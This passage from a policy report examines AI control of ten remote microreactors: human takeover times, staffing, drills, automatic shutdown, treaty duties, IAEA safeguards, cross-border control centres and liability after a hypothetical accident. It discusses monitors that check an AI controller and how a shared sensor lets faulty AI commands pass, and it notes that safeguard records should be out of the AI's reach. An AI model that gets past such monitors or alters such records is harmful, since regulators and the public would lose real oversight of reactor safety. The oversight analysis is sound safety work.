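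The people who missed the false ticks were not licensed operators. When the researchers repeated the test with a crew at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything and did not make this mistake. The plant had written this practice into its rules and trained people in it. Over-reliance is therefore not inevitable, though it is unclear whether such habits would last through years of correct ticks.

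None of these experiments reproduces the hardest case, in which someone watches an AI do well for months and then has to take over. Arigi and Eitrheim acknowledge that simulator studies are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes newer Halden tests in which a single operator faces automation that hides a fault or works against another automatic system, but gives no results. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *A human reliability analysis (HRA) taxonomy for small modular reactors (SMR)* (2026) notes that much of what is known about human reliability at nuclear plants comes from people manually running one reactor from a dedicated control room.

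Regulators are still working out what to require. The NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) include an April report on remote operation and a May report on autonomous operation. Until better evidence exists, the licence holder will have to measure how well its own staff can take back control.

### Fast events and slow ones

Research on automated cars usually measures takeover as the seconds between an alert and the driver's first movement of the wheel or pedals. Those figures are of little use for a reactor, where the difficult part is finding out what is wrong. Startle also matters less when nobody has to act in the first minute. A reactor can also shut down and stay safe, which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

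Loss of awareness, over-reliance and fading skill do carry over, since none of them depends on speed. Confusing alarms also carry over, so the licence holder should check that no alarm at the ten reactors stops sounding because the software rejects a reading as too extreme.

Slow failures can also go unnoticed until there is little time to respond. Bainbridge warns that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. If a pump is wearing out, the control system can make up for the lost flow for hours, so the temperature looks normal until the system can no longer compensate. The operator may then have only twenty minutes to act before a shutdown, even though the first sign of trouble appeared six hours before it. The alarm should therefore respond to how much the control system is compensating as well as to the temperature.

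### Is there enough time?

A person can count as a safeguard against an event only if:

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + margin

The time operators have to respond starts when the plant begins to go wrong, so a late alarm leaves them less of it. They still need time to understand the situation after they take control, as the Air France 447 crash showed.

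In the invented record where the monitor disconnected the AI at 625 °C, the licensed operator accepted control about two and a half minutes after the system alerted them, and took another 21 minutes to find the low coolant flow. Allowing 3 minutes to notice, 21 to understand, 2 to decide and 7 to act gives 33 minutes, and adding a 50% margin brings the total to about 50. If conventional control could have held the temperature for 90 minutes before the protection system shut the reactor down, the operator passes the test.

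If the temperature were rising at 2 °C per second, the fastest rate used in calculating the switching point, it would go from 625 °C to the shutdown limit of 650 °C in 12.5 seconds. No licensed operator could notice, understand, decide and act in that time, so only automatic equipment can count as a safeguard.

The time needed to understand a fault is the easiest to underestimate. Bye's presentation plots how long crews in the Halden simulator took to diagnose one. They took between 400 and 1,000 seconds (about 7 to 17 minutes) in a typical version of the scenario, and between 600 and 2,600 seconds (10 to 43 minutes) in a complex version. These crews were already at the controls, so a person called in from other work might need longer. With 43 minutes to understand the fault, the total for the low coolant flow would be 55 minutes, or about 83 with the margin, which still passes, but only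 narrowly.

The licence holder should measure how quickly staff take back control in unannounced drills on ordinary shifts, including at four in the morning, and should plan for the slow responses rather than the average one. It needs many drills, because 60 without a late response show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 20 responses would be late.

### Two licensed operators for ten reactors

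The time test assumes that somebody is free to answer. Suppose each of the ten reactors needs a person once every two days, for 30 minutes each time. Together they need someone five times a day, for a total of 2.5 hours. That is an average load of 0.104 operators (2.5 hours divided by 24), so two people seem more than enough.

An average does not show how often calls overlap, but a formula from telephone engineering does. If calls arrive independently and at random, their lengths vary randomly around the average, and a call waits when both operators are busy, the chance of having to wait is:

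a² / (2 + a)

where a is the average load. With a = 0.104, this is 0.0108 / 2.104, or about 0.5%. The ten reactors make 1,825 calls a year, so about nine of them would find both operators busy. Those nine would wait 16 minutes on average, which the reactor with low coolant flow could tolerate.

The result is sensitive to some ordinary events. If one operator leaves the room, the other will be busy for about 10% of the calls that arrive meanwhile. If calls take two hours instead of 30 minutes, the load rises to 0.417 and the chance that both operators are busy to about 7%. Longer calls are also likely to be the more serious ones.

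The formula also treats an operator who isn't handling a call as free, although that person is supposed to be watching the other reactors. During any call, one person must watch nine reactors. The Halden pairs missed an abnormal rise in power when each pair shared six reactors, so the licence holder should rely on alarms rather than an operator to detect a second problem.

### When all ten call at once

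The calculation's most important assumption is that the calls are independent. One faulty update could disconnect the AI at all ten reactors within a minute. A storm could have a similar effect by damaging power lines and sensors at several sites. Halden researchers were asking about this more than a decade ago. Berg (2013) lists as an open question whether small crews could handle a loss of the grid at every unit.

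Suppose all ten reactors need help at the same time, and each needs one operator for 30 minutes. The two licensed operators take 3 minutes to notice, so they finish the first two reactors after 33 minutes, the next two after 63, and the third pair after 93. They wouldn't get to the last pair for about two hours. If every reactor shuts down after 90 minutes without help, the operators save four, and six towns lose power.

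The yearly figures would hardly reveal this. One such event a year adds eight calls that have to wait to the usual nine, so the share of calls that find both operators busy rises from 0.5% to 0.9%. A manager could reasonably conclude that staffing was fine. But the eight extra calls all come in the same hour, so the operators are least available when several reactors need them.

More staff would help only if they were already at the centre. Five people there could deal with all ten reactors in 63 minutes. If two were on shift and the rest on call, another six people would have to arrive within an hour, which would leave no margin. They would also arrive without knowing what had happened, as the captain of Air France 447 did.

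It is cheaper to reduce the work people must do when several reactors need them at once. The licence holder already plans to introduce updates at one reactor first and then at three, which limits how many can fail together because of an update. For storms, it should let one operator put all ten reactors on the conventional timetable with a single command, through controls that do not depend on the AI. The system should also rank calls by how long each reactor has left before it shuts down, rather than by the order in which the calls arrive.

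If the crew still cannot deal with every reactor in time, the licence holder should decide beforehand which ones to let shut down, so that two tired people don't have to choose while ten alarms are sounding. The crew should deal with the reactor for a town that has a hospital and no other source of heat before the reactor for a town with a working gas boiler.

### Practice, routine control and automatic shutdown

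There are three main ways to make takeover more reliable, and each deals with only part of the problem.

**Practising takeovers** maintains skills that operators rarely use. Bainbridge argues that a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. The ten reactors require few fast reactions, so the licence holder could afford frequent practice on a modest simulator. New tools may also make training scenarios easier to prepare. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that two companies, Nuclearn and GSE Solutions, plan to let instructors write them in ordinary language.

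Operators cannot rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommends training them in general problem-solving strategies rather than a fixed response to each fault. For the ten reactors, some exercises should present a fault that no procedure covers, and some should have all ten reactors need attention at the same time.

People should practise more as the AI improves, because they will handle fewer real calls. If five crews of two share the 1,825 calls a year, each person handles about 180. If the AI improves until there is only one call per reactor every two months, each person handles about six a year. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, yet the licence holder would be tempted to cut training because so little was going wrong.

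**Keeping people active in routine control** maintains their skill and awareness. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. At the ten reactors, each person could set the power of one reactor for an hour per eight-hour shift. That would take up six of the 240 reactor-hours in a day, so the AI would still set the power 97.5% of the time. The monitor should check the person's commands as it checks the AI's.

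Practising manual control leads to some extra human error and slightly less efficient operation. The licence holder should schedule it for quiet periods, such as a calm afternoon rather than a storm, because operators need the automation more when they are busy. Bainbridge cites experiments in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a simulated cockpit, where the work was more complicated.

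Bye proposes keeping operators active by having a language model mix good and bad advice at random, so that they have to think about all of it, and calls this a "wild idea". Bainbridge had already warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The warning seems right for a working plant, where someone might follow the bad advice or reject good advice in an emergency. Deliberately bad advice belongs in simulator exercises, like the ones at the advice stage.

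**Automatic shutdown** removes the deadline. The protection system acts first, and a licensed operator then confirms that the chain reaction has stopped and the core is cooling. Bainbridge calls this the straightforward solution where shutting down is simple and cheap. It suits the ten reactors because each stays safe afterwards without human help.

The confirmation must come after the shutdown. If the system waited for a person's approval first, keeping the reactor within its limits would again depend on that person's reaction time. The Halden participants accepted false ticks, so a person who only clicks on a green tick has confirmed very little. The confirmation should therefore use sensors other than the ones that produced the message "shutdown complete".

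A needless shutdown leaves a town without power. The licensed operators would also have to restart the reactors, and could have ten to restart after a shared fault, so they need to practise that as well.

The ten reactors need all three, in different amounts. Automatic equipment should handle every event that fails the time test. For slower events, people need a regular hour of manual control, and more drills as real calls become rarer. If the licence holder can do only one of these properly, it should choose automatic shutdown, because only that works when nobody answers a call.

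### A person who cannot act in time

A critic might say that much of this is for show. If the dangerous events happen too fast for people to respond and the slow ones end in a safe automatic shutdown, the two licensed operators are there to reassure the public and perhaps to take the blame. Bainbridge offers some support for this view, since one reason she gives for why people will remain in automated systems is that the public will not accept high-risk systems without them. Bye asks whether human oversight is possible without human insight.

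A safety case should not count a person as a safeguard against an event that happens too fast for them to act. Engineers can check for this by analysing each event as if nobody responded to the call, much as they do when checking whether a plant is operator-independent. If the reactor would leave its safety limits and the person could not have acted in time, the design needs another automatic safeguard, not another operator in the control room.

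But people at the ten reactors also do work for which they have minutes or hours, rather than 12.5 seconds. They decide whether to restart after an unexplained shutdown, and whether an emergency justifies departing from the licence. They can also notice that the AI is keeping a reactor well within its limits while a town goes without heat. This work requires someone who understands the reactor and has the authority to overrule the AI.

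Morrow and Hughes Green distinguish designs that leave people only a basic manual shutdown from highly autonomous designs that still rely on people to step in when something unforeseen happens. The first kind requires little of people and can be openly described that way. In the second kind, human presence is most likely to become a pretence, because people must handle the hardest cases with the least practice.

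For each event, the licence holder should write down what it expects a person to do, how long they have, and which drill shows that they can do it. If it cannot specify the time and the drill, it should stop describing that person as a safeguard.

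## Dealing with the international body and with other states

Country A's regulator can decide by itself whether the AI may control the ten reactors. But Country A also has treaty duties to other states and to the IAEA, and the developer works in a country where the regulator has no power. If the licence holder later moves the control centre abroad, the regulator will also have no power over the people at the controls.

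### What the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires

The main safety treaty for nuclear power is the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994). Its preamble describes it as an "incentive Convention" that commits states to fundamental principles and not to detailed standards. If Country A has joined, it must:

- forbid anyone to run a nuclear plant without a licence, inspect the plants, and enforce the rules, if necessary by suspending or revoking a licence;
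- give its regulator enough authority, skill, money and staff, and keep it separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy;
- place the prime responsibility for safety on the licence holder, and take steps to ensure that the licence holder meets it; and
- take account of what people can and cannot do, throughout the life of the plant.

Country A therefore keeps its own duty even though the licence holder has the prime responsibility. If the licence holder lost everyone who could judge an update, Country A would have to require it either to hire such people or to stop using the AI.

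The treaty does not mention AI, but several of its articles affect an AI controller. The technologies in a plant must be "proven by experience or qualified by testing or analysis", and a controller that has never run a reactor can qualify only by testing or analysis. Engineering support must be available for the whole life of the plant, which gives Country A a reason to ask what happens if the developer goes out of business. Enough qualified staff must be available "in or for" each plant, which seems to allow a crew at a remote centre if the crew is large enough.

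States enforce the treaty by reviewing each other. Each reports on how it has carried out its duties, and the others discuss the report and ask questions at meetings held no more than three years apart. The treaty provides for no fines or inspectors, and if two states disagree about what it means, they consult at a meeting. Other governments could embarrass Country A by asking why two people are enough for ten reactors, but they could not make it assign a third person.

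The treaty covers only land-based civil nuclear power plants, which leaves out research reactors like Purdue's, military reactors, and reactors on ships or barges. This gap may grow, because the US proposal for microreactors lists maritime applications as a possible use. A plant that has permanently shut down stays under the treaty until its fuel has been removed from the core and safely stored, and the regulator has agreed to a decommissioning programme. The UK government's *UK 9th national report* therefore counts all 15 of the country's reactors, including some that no longer generate electricity but still contain fuel.

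The ten reactors are on land and supply towns with power, so the treaty covers them, but it doesn't clearly cover their control centre. The treaty defines a "nuclear installation" as the plant plus certain facilities for radioactive material on the same site, and the centre is on another site and contains no radioactive material. This hardly matters while the centre is in Country A, because Country A must make sure the reactors run safely wherever the crew sits, but it would matter if the centre were in a country with no reactors.

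### What the IAEA can insist on

The IAEA has four kinds of work that people often confuse, and only some of it is binding on states.

| IAEA work | Binding on Country A? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | No, unless Country A adopts them in its own law or accepts them as a condition of IAEA help | How to regulate, design and run a plant safely |
| Safety review missions | No. Country A has to invite the team and may reject its advice | How well a regulator or plant compares with the standards |
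| Safeguards inspections | Yes, under an agreement between Country A and the IAEA | Whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use |
| Accident notification | Yes, under a 1986 convention | Accidents whose radioactive release may significantly affect another state |

None of this gives the IAEA power to license a plant, approve its software or order the removal of an AI from its controls. The IAEA's licensing guide leaves even the form of a licence to each state's legal framework. If the developer in Country B advertised its controller as meeting IAEA standards, Country A's regulator should treat this as the seller's claim and ask for evidence.

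The duty to report accidents depends on radiation. If a bad update shut down all ten reactors and blacked out ten towns without releasing radiation, the 1986 convention would not require Country A to notify anyone, even if a plant in another country was about to install the same update. The Convention on Nuclear Safety does require states to ensure that plants share important operating experience with international bodies and other operators and regulators, but it sets no deadline and does not define "important". Country A should therefore set its own rule, such as telling other users' regulators within a day.

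### The IAEA's work on AI

The IAEA held a technical meeting on AI across the nuclear field in 2021. In September 2025 it published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, its most detailed guidance for power plants so far. An editorial note says that the publication does not address "questions of responsibility, legal or otherwise". The publication presents the opinions of experts rather than a consensus of member states, and it leaves the safety and security of AI to a later one.

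The guidance is more useful on how to hand over control. It describes a staged handover like the one planned for the ten reactors, and notes that a person who accepts every recommendation is not acting as a safeguard. It also calls for ways to explain an AI's decisions and for recourse when the AI makes errors, but does not specify who should provide them.

The guidance on reactor control is hard to follow. It recommends strict limits on an AI that controls a reactor, so that the AI cannot make decisions that could lead to a meltdown. Shortly afterwards, it recommends isolating AI from safety-critical systems "such as reactor control". A supporter of the plan for the ten reactors could quote the first recommendation, and an opponent could quote the second.

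Later IAEA work has been broader. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium* reports that a December 2025 symposium covered both AI in the nuclear industry and nuclear power for AI data centres. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* describes a research project that will look for ways to protect AI at nuclear facilities, including small modular reactors, from attacks such as data manipulation.

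The IAEA's latest meeting on the subject, the *Technical Meeting on Artificial Intelligence Use in Nuclear Operations*, ended in Vienna on 4 December 2026. Its information sheet describes a working group of 30 states and more than 130 experts, with seven task forces on subjects such as human factors, cybersecurity and training. The suggested topics for the meeting included autonomous operation, remote operation and how to classify AI for safety, but not legal responsibility or safeguards inspections. The meeting was open to members of the working group and to states that have nuclear plants, are building their first or are well on the way to one, so a country that only hosted a control centre might not have qualified.

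Other bodies have not settled who is responsible either. IEC's *Nuclear facilities instrumentation and control and electrical power systems artificial intelligence applications*, from the body that writes international electrical standards, proposes a structure for future standards on nuclear AI and a working group to write them. The joint paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (2024) states that it is neither requirements nor guidance. VCDNP's *Past Present and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* (2025), from a Vienna research centre on disarmament and non-proliferation, argues that "we must retain ultimate responsibility for what the machines do", but "we" could mean the licence holder, the regulator or the government. The 1994 treaty is clearer than these newer documents because it names the licence holder.

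### Safeguards where nobody works

Safeguards are the checks by which the IAEA verifies that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Suppose Country A has no nuclear weapons and has agreed to safeguards on all its nuclear material, and that each reactor contains 400 kg of uranium, of which 19.75% is uranium-235, the kind that sustains the chain reaction. Each core then holds 79 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 75 kg at this enrichment as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb, so even one of these small reactors holds enough to concern inspectors.

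**Access.** Country A signed the agreement, so it must give the inspectors access, and it will normally pass the practical work to the licence holder. At an ordinary plant, staff open the gate, check radiation levels and show the inspectors around, but the ten sites have no staff. The IAEA may carry out some routine inspections without notice. If the nearest person with a key is a day's journey away, the licence holder will know about such an inspection a day before the inspectors can enter.

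The remote centre could unlock the gate unless the communications link had failed, but nobody would be there to escort the inspectors. Training two people in each town as escorts would be better. They would need keys, radiation training and a way to reach the centre, but not an operator's licence. The AI should have no part in deciding whether the gate opens.

**Records.** Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they find. At the ten reactors, the AI might record how much power each reactor produced, which helps inspectors estimate how much uranium-235 remains and how much plutonium has formed. A reactor uses a little over a gram of uranium-235 to produce one megawatt of heat for a day, so one that produces 5 megawatts all year uses about 2 kg. If the AI's record were wrong by 10%, the estimate would be wrong by about 0.2 kg, far less than 75 kg.

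A false record of whether anyone had opened the core would be much more serious, because all 79 kg could be missing. Evidence that the core has stayed closed should therefore come from the IAEA's own seals and cameras, on equipment that the AI cannot read or change. If one program kept both the power record and the record of core openings, an intruder who took it over could make the two agree.

Participants in the regulators' exercise that OECD NEA organised with an IAEA network suggested independent checks on data, traceability and audits, according to ANS. For power records, this means keeping the original sensor readings and labelling any value that software estimated, so that an inspector can tell measurements from estimates.

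The proposed US Part 57 would require a check of more highly enriched fuel every six months at sites without staff. If Country A copied this rule, the licence holder would make 20 checks a year at the ten reactors instead of ten. More frequent checks make sense because no one is there to notice a broken lock or a missing container. But nobody can count the fuel inside a sealed, running reactor, so the check would mostly cover seals, serial numbers and anything in storage. A camera could do much of this, and the licence holder would be tempted to rely on one. Country A should require a person to visit for every check, since the rule is meant to make up for the absence of people.

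These national checks cannot replace the IAEA's. A national inventory helps show whether someone has stolen fuel from the licence holder. IAEA inspectors must also consider whether the state itself has diverted fuel and falsified the records, so they cannot rely on records that only Country A controls.

### Ships and aircraft

Shipping already has international rules for vessels that people run from another country. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) dates the IMO's first reviews of its rules on autonomous ships to 2018, so binding rules would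 have taken about 14 years. Until 2032 the code binds states no more than an IAEA safety standard does, although the older safety treaties for ships still apply.

Under the full text of the code, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times, even when software is steering. The master may work at a remote centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several people may serve as master during one voyage, but only one at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The code does not directly limit how many ships one master may have.

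It also deals with remote centres in ways that would suit reactors:

- A centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The certificate comes from the ship's flag state (the country that registers it) or from an organisation that the flag state recognises.
- When a ship changes flag, its certificates lapse.
- If a centre operates several ships, each flag state involved has to approve the plan for sharing out the staff.
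- A software update that could affect a system's compatibility, security or stability may lead to a new survey.
- Two places may not control a ship at the same time, and both the ship and the centre must show clearly which place has control.

Because the flag state certifies the centre wherever it is, moving the centre abroad does not remove it from the flag state's supervision. A nuclear regulator could keep similar supervision by approving a control centre separately for each reactor. Shipping also has a check that reactors lack, because ships call at foreign ports, where officials can inspect them and detain unsafe ones under the binding treaties.

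The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards, and states must formally declare any they do not follow. The 1944 Chicago Convention also requires an aircraft without a pilot on board to have special permission from each state it flies over. New ICAO standards for remotely piloted aircraft on international flights were due to apply from 26 November 2026. They are written for aircraft whose remote pilot can intervene, and ICAO has excluded aircraft that allow no intervention. An unattended reactor would be closer to the excluded aircraft.

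These rules are more uniform than nuclear ones, but national authorities, rather than either body, license individual ships and aircraft, as they do reactors.

### When the control centre moves abroad

When the reactors and the control centre are in Country A and the developer is in Country B, Country A's regulator can reach almost everything it needs. It can inspect the reactors, visit the centre at night and order the licence holder to switch off the AI, but it has no power to enter the developer's offices. The purchase contract and the developer's limited licence can require the developer to open its records. If the developer refuses, the regulator can ban the AI from the reactors, but it needs help from Country B's government or courts to get the records.

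Now suppose the licence holder moves the centre to Country C, where wages are lower and licensed operators are easier to find. Country C has no reactors. The table shows what each party could then do.

| Place | Who can inspect it | Who can give orders | What nobody can do without a new agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors in Country A | Country A's regulator; IAEA inspectors, for safeguards | Country A's regulator | No gap |
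| Control centre in Country C | Country C's authorities, under general laws such as those on workplaces; Country A's regulator, if Country C consents | Country A's regulator can order the licence holder to change how it runs the centre; Country C's government can close the building | Enter without warning to check nuclear safety |
| Developer in Country B | Country B's authorities, under general laws; Country A's regulator, if the developer and Country B consent | Country B's government can stop exports; Country A's regulator can ban the AI at the reactors | Make a surprise inspection of how the developer trains the AI for nuclear use |

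Suppose someone at the centre tells Country A's regulator that only one licensed operator has been working night shifts. When the centre was in Country A, an inspector could have gone there the same night. In Country C, the inspector needs permission to enter. Country C's officials may have no nuclear law to apply, because it has never licensed a reactor and may not regard a room full of screens as a nuclear facility.

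Country A's regulator can still demand the login records and order the licence holder to put a second person on shift. If it doesn't believe the answer, it can order all ten reactors onto their conventional timetable or shut them down. It can enforce these orders because the reactors are in Country A. But changing the timetable or shutting the reactors down would be a severe response to a suspicion that one visit could have settled.

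Country C could also disrupt the centre's work without meaning to. Its police might seize the centre's computers in an unrelated investigation, or a new data law might stop the centre from receiving foreign operating data. According to the IAEA guidance, companies sharing restricted nuclear data may need export licences and must follow laws on data sovereignty. The licence holder would have to check these rules in all three countries, and any of the rules could change.

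Country A should therefore refuse the move until it has an agreement with Country C. The agreement would let Country A's inspectors enter the centre at any time without notice, and Country C would recognise the operators' licences from Country A. Except in an emergency, Country C would have to warn Country A before closing the centre or cutting its links. The two countries would also decide in advance who investigates an accident. If the centre later ran reactors in a fourth country as well, both countries with reactors should have to approve how it divides its staff, as flag states do for ships.

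An agreement can fail, so the licence holder also needs equipment in Country A. Each reactor should have a switch, controlled by people in Country A, that blocks all commands from abroad. A backup centre should be ready to take over, and the reactors should accept commands from only one centre at a time. The conventional timetable can keep the reactors steady while a crew travels to the backup centre, so the crew need not live nearby. The licence holder should practise the changeover without warning the centre in Country C, since a real loss of the link would come without warning.

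At meetings under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, Country A would still have to report on the reactors, because they are under its jurisdiction. Country C would have no nuclear installation to report on.

### Should the IAEA do more?

An international body could close some of these gaps, and states have previously considered giving the IAEA a stronger role in safety. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, its director general proposed that IAEA teams review one reactor in ten, chosen at random, over three years. Member states adopted an action plan that kept reviews voluntary. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to strengthen its rules on plant design, including for existing plants. In 2015 the treaty's members instead adopted a non-binding declaration of principles.

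For AI controllers, the IAEA could take on more work in several ways, from the least intrusive to the most:

1. It could offer review missions that specialise in AI control, which states would invite as they do now.
2. It could run a shared register of faults, and states would agree to report any serious fault in an AI controller within a fixed time.
3. States could adopt a binding code on remote and autonomous reactors, after a voluntary period like the one for ships.
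4. The IAEA could approve AI controllers itself, and states would accept its approval or even need it.

Governments object to the more intrusive options on grounds of sovereignty. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, responsibility rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. If an IAEA-approved controller failed, Country A would have to deal with the consequences of a decision it had not made. Even the European Union, which can make binding law for its members, has been careful about sovereignty. In a directive, the Council of the European Union (2009) described national responsibility for nuclear safety as "the fundamental principle" of international nuclear safety regulation. *Council Directive 2011/70/Euratom* (2011), on spent fuel and radioactive waste, adds that the licence holder's prime responsibility "can not be delegated".

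Capacity is a problem for the IAEA as well as for its members. Its AI working group includes only about a sixth of its member states, and testing every new version of a controller would take far more work than advising on AI. A small country with ten microreactors may have nobody who can examine a trained model. Such countries would gain most from international help, but they might come to treat IAEA advice as approval because they couldn't check it.

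The IAEA's purpose is another reason not to make it a licensing body. Under its statute, it seeks to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires states to separate their regulators from bodies that promote nuclear energy, but an IAEA that approved controllers would be both regulating and promoting it. Also, if the IAEA approved a flawed controller, every country that relied on the approval would install the same flawed controller.

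These objections apply strongly to international approval but only weakly to a register of faults, which would leave every decision with national regulators and give them information that none of them can collect alone. Reporting would have to be mandatory, because a developer has little reason to tell customers in one country about a failure in another. Countries that use the same controller could start the register without waiting for the whole IAEA to agree.

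Specialist review missions also seem worthwhile if the team publishes its findings and Country A's regulator publicly explains why it rejects any of them. A binding code should wait until some reactors have run under AI control, since states would otherwise be writing rules for machines that nobody has operated. Shipping will have needed 14 years, which is a reason to start the voluntary version soon. Until a code exists, Country A will have to negotiate its own agreements with Countries B and C, and it will have the most leverage before it gives the AI control.

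## Assigning fault and paying for damage after an accident

Suppose the safety case for the ten reactors turns out to be wrong. Version 3.2 of the AI is in use, although its tests gave 44 unusual results on days when one sensor was out of service. On a cold night that sensor fails, and the AI sends a series of bad commands. The monitor relies on the same sensor, so it lets them through. The protection system acts too late because of an undiscovered design error, and radioactive material reaches the town.

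After a nuclear accident, families may have to leave their homes and dairy farmers may have to throw away their milk. They need money within weeks, but finding out who was at fault could take years. Nuclear liability law therefore sets out who must pay without requiring proof of fault.

### Who pays under the treaties

Two main treaties govern liability for nuclear accidents. The Paris Convention of 1960 covers mostly western European states. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) gives its text with later amendments. The Vienna Convention of 1963 plays much the same role for states in other regions.

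The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the treaty's official commentary, sets out the principles. The licence holder's liability is strict, so the farmer must prove that radiation spoiled the milk but not that anyone made a mistake. Liability is also exclusive, or "channelled" to the licence holder, so the farmer cannot sue the developer, the reactor's builder or the licensed operator on duty. The licence holder must carry insurance or other financial security, and the treaty sets a minimum amount of liability. Under the current text, people can claim for death or injury up to 30 years after the accident, and for other losses up to ten. The licence holder is exempt only if armed conflict, civil war or insurrection directly caused the accident, so it would still have to pay if criminals had hacked the AI.

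After paying, the licence holder can recover money from someone else (recourse) only if a contract expressly allows it or an individual meant to cause the damage. Intent gives recourse against that individual, not against the employer. If an engineer in Country B had sabotaged the update, the licence holder could pursue the engineer, who could never pay. If the developer had known about the fault and kept quiet to avoid losing a customer, it would owe nothing without a recourse clause, because it would not have intended any damage.

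The amounts rose in 2022, and a state in the revised Paris Convention must now make the licence holder liable for at least €700 million per accident. The state may reduce this to €70 million for an installation that is unlikely to do much harm, but public money must then cover the difference. The supplementary Brussels treaty adds more public money, up to a total of €1.5 billion. The revised Vienna Convention sets a minimum of 300 million special drawing rights, an International Monetary Fund unit (a little over $400 million).

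Suppose Country A belongs to the Paris and Brussels treaties and has chosen the €70 million limit. The figures in the second column below are far too high for such a small reactor, but they show what happens when every layer is used.

| Who pays | Damage of €200 million | Damage of €1.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Licence holder's insurer | €70 million | €70 million |
| Country A | €130 million | €1,130 million |
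| All Brussels treaty members together | Nothing | €300 million |
| Nobody, unless Country A volunteers | Nothing | €100 million |

The developer does not appear in the table, although its update helped to cause the accident. If damage is €200 million, what it pays depends on the purchase contract:

- With no recourse clause, it pays nothing.
- With a clause capped at €20 million, it repays up to €20 million, probably to the insurer that compensated the victims.
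- With an uncapped clause, it could owe the full €200 million, because the Brussels treaty lets states that contributed share in the licence holder's right of recourse. In practice it could pay only what it owned.

The developer would reply that the licence holder saw the 44 unusual results and accepted the update anyway. A recourse clause should therefore specify how to divide the loss when both companies contributed to it.

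One faulty update could also cause releases at several reactors. Under the treaties, a "series of occurrences having the same origin" is a single incident. If three reactors leaked, the licence holder could therefore argue that one €70 million limit covers all three leaks. Country A should settle this in its own law before the AI takes control.

Channelling protects the developer only in courts that apply it. If Country B has joined none of the treaties, a victim might sue the developer there under ordinary law. After the Fukushima accident, American sailors brought a case in California against General Electric, which had designed reactors at the plant. The courts dismissed the case in favour of Japan's courts, but only after years of litigation.

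### The American system

American law protects suppliers differently. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a victim can still sue the developer, but the plant's cover pays for anyone who is legally liable. Brown (2021), in a comment for a group of energy contractors, calls this the "omnibus" feature. After a severe release, the plant's owner must also give up most of its legal defences, which comes close to strict liability.

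Large reactors have two layers of cover. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that amount, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if needed. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion. An owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, which protects the owner but could delay payments to victims.

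No American accident has come close to using all this money. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers paid about $71 million for Three Mile Island, including legal costs. Fukushima cost far more. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* reports that evacuees had received over ¥11 trillion by late 2025. Japan sets no limit on a licence holder's liability, but the government still had to step in because the company could not cover the claims alone.

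Small reactors have much less private cover, and those that produce less than 100 megawatts of electricity are not part of the shared layer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* (2026) requires $2.5 million of cover for a commercial reactor that produces between one and ten megawatts of heat. The federal government pays up to $500 million beyond that amount.

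If each of the ten reactors produces 5 megawatts of heat and an accident causes $200 million in damage, the insurer would pay $2.5 million and taxpayers would pay $197.5 million. The developer would normally pay nothing. Under the current fee schedule, the government would charge $150 a year per reactor for this coverage.

The proposed Part 57 could reduce both the required insurance cover and the fee. According to the NRC's notice in the Federal Register, the agency would decide on any reduction when it reviewed an application, considering factors such as the price of private insurance and the reactor's size, location and purpose. If it cut the required cover to $1 million, the money available to victims would hardly change, but taxpayers would start paying sooner and the insurer would have less reason to ask how the AI worked. In early 2025, by contrast, the Congressional Research Service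 reported that the NRC was studying higher cover for reactors under 100 megawatts.

American suppliers could have to help pay for nuclear accidents abroad. The United States belongs to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, whose members contribute to a shared fund after a large accident in any member country. Britain joined on 1 January 2026, according to the UK government's *Nuclear third party liability for advanced nuclear technologies*. Congress decided that nuclear suppliers would pay the American share. The U.S. Code's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage contingent cost allocation* defines suppliers to include companies that provide services or technology for a plant's operation, which seems to cover an AI developer. The developer could therefore have to help pay for a foreign accident in which its software played no part, while paying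 nothing towards one that its software caused.

### Does channelling make developers careless?

Channelling liability gives victims one insured defendant to sue in one court. Without it, they might have to find out whether a sensor, a monitor or a neural network had failed, and then sue a company abroad that might be bankrupt. Channelling also lets insurers put all their capacity behind one policy instead of dividing it among dozens of suppliers who face the same risk.

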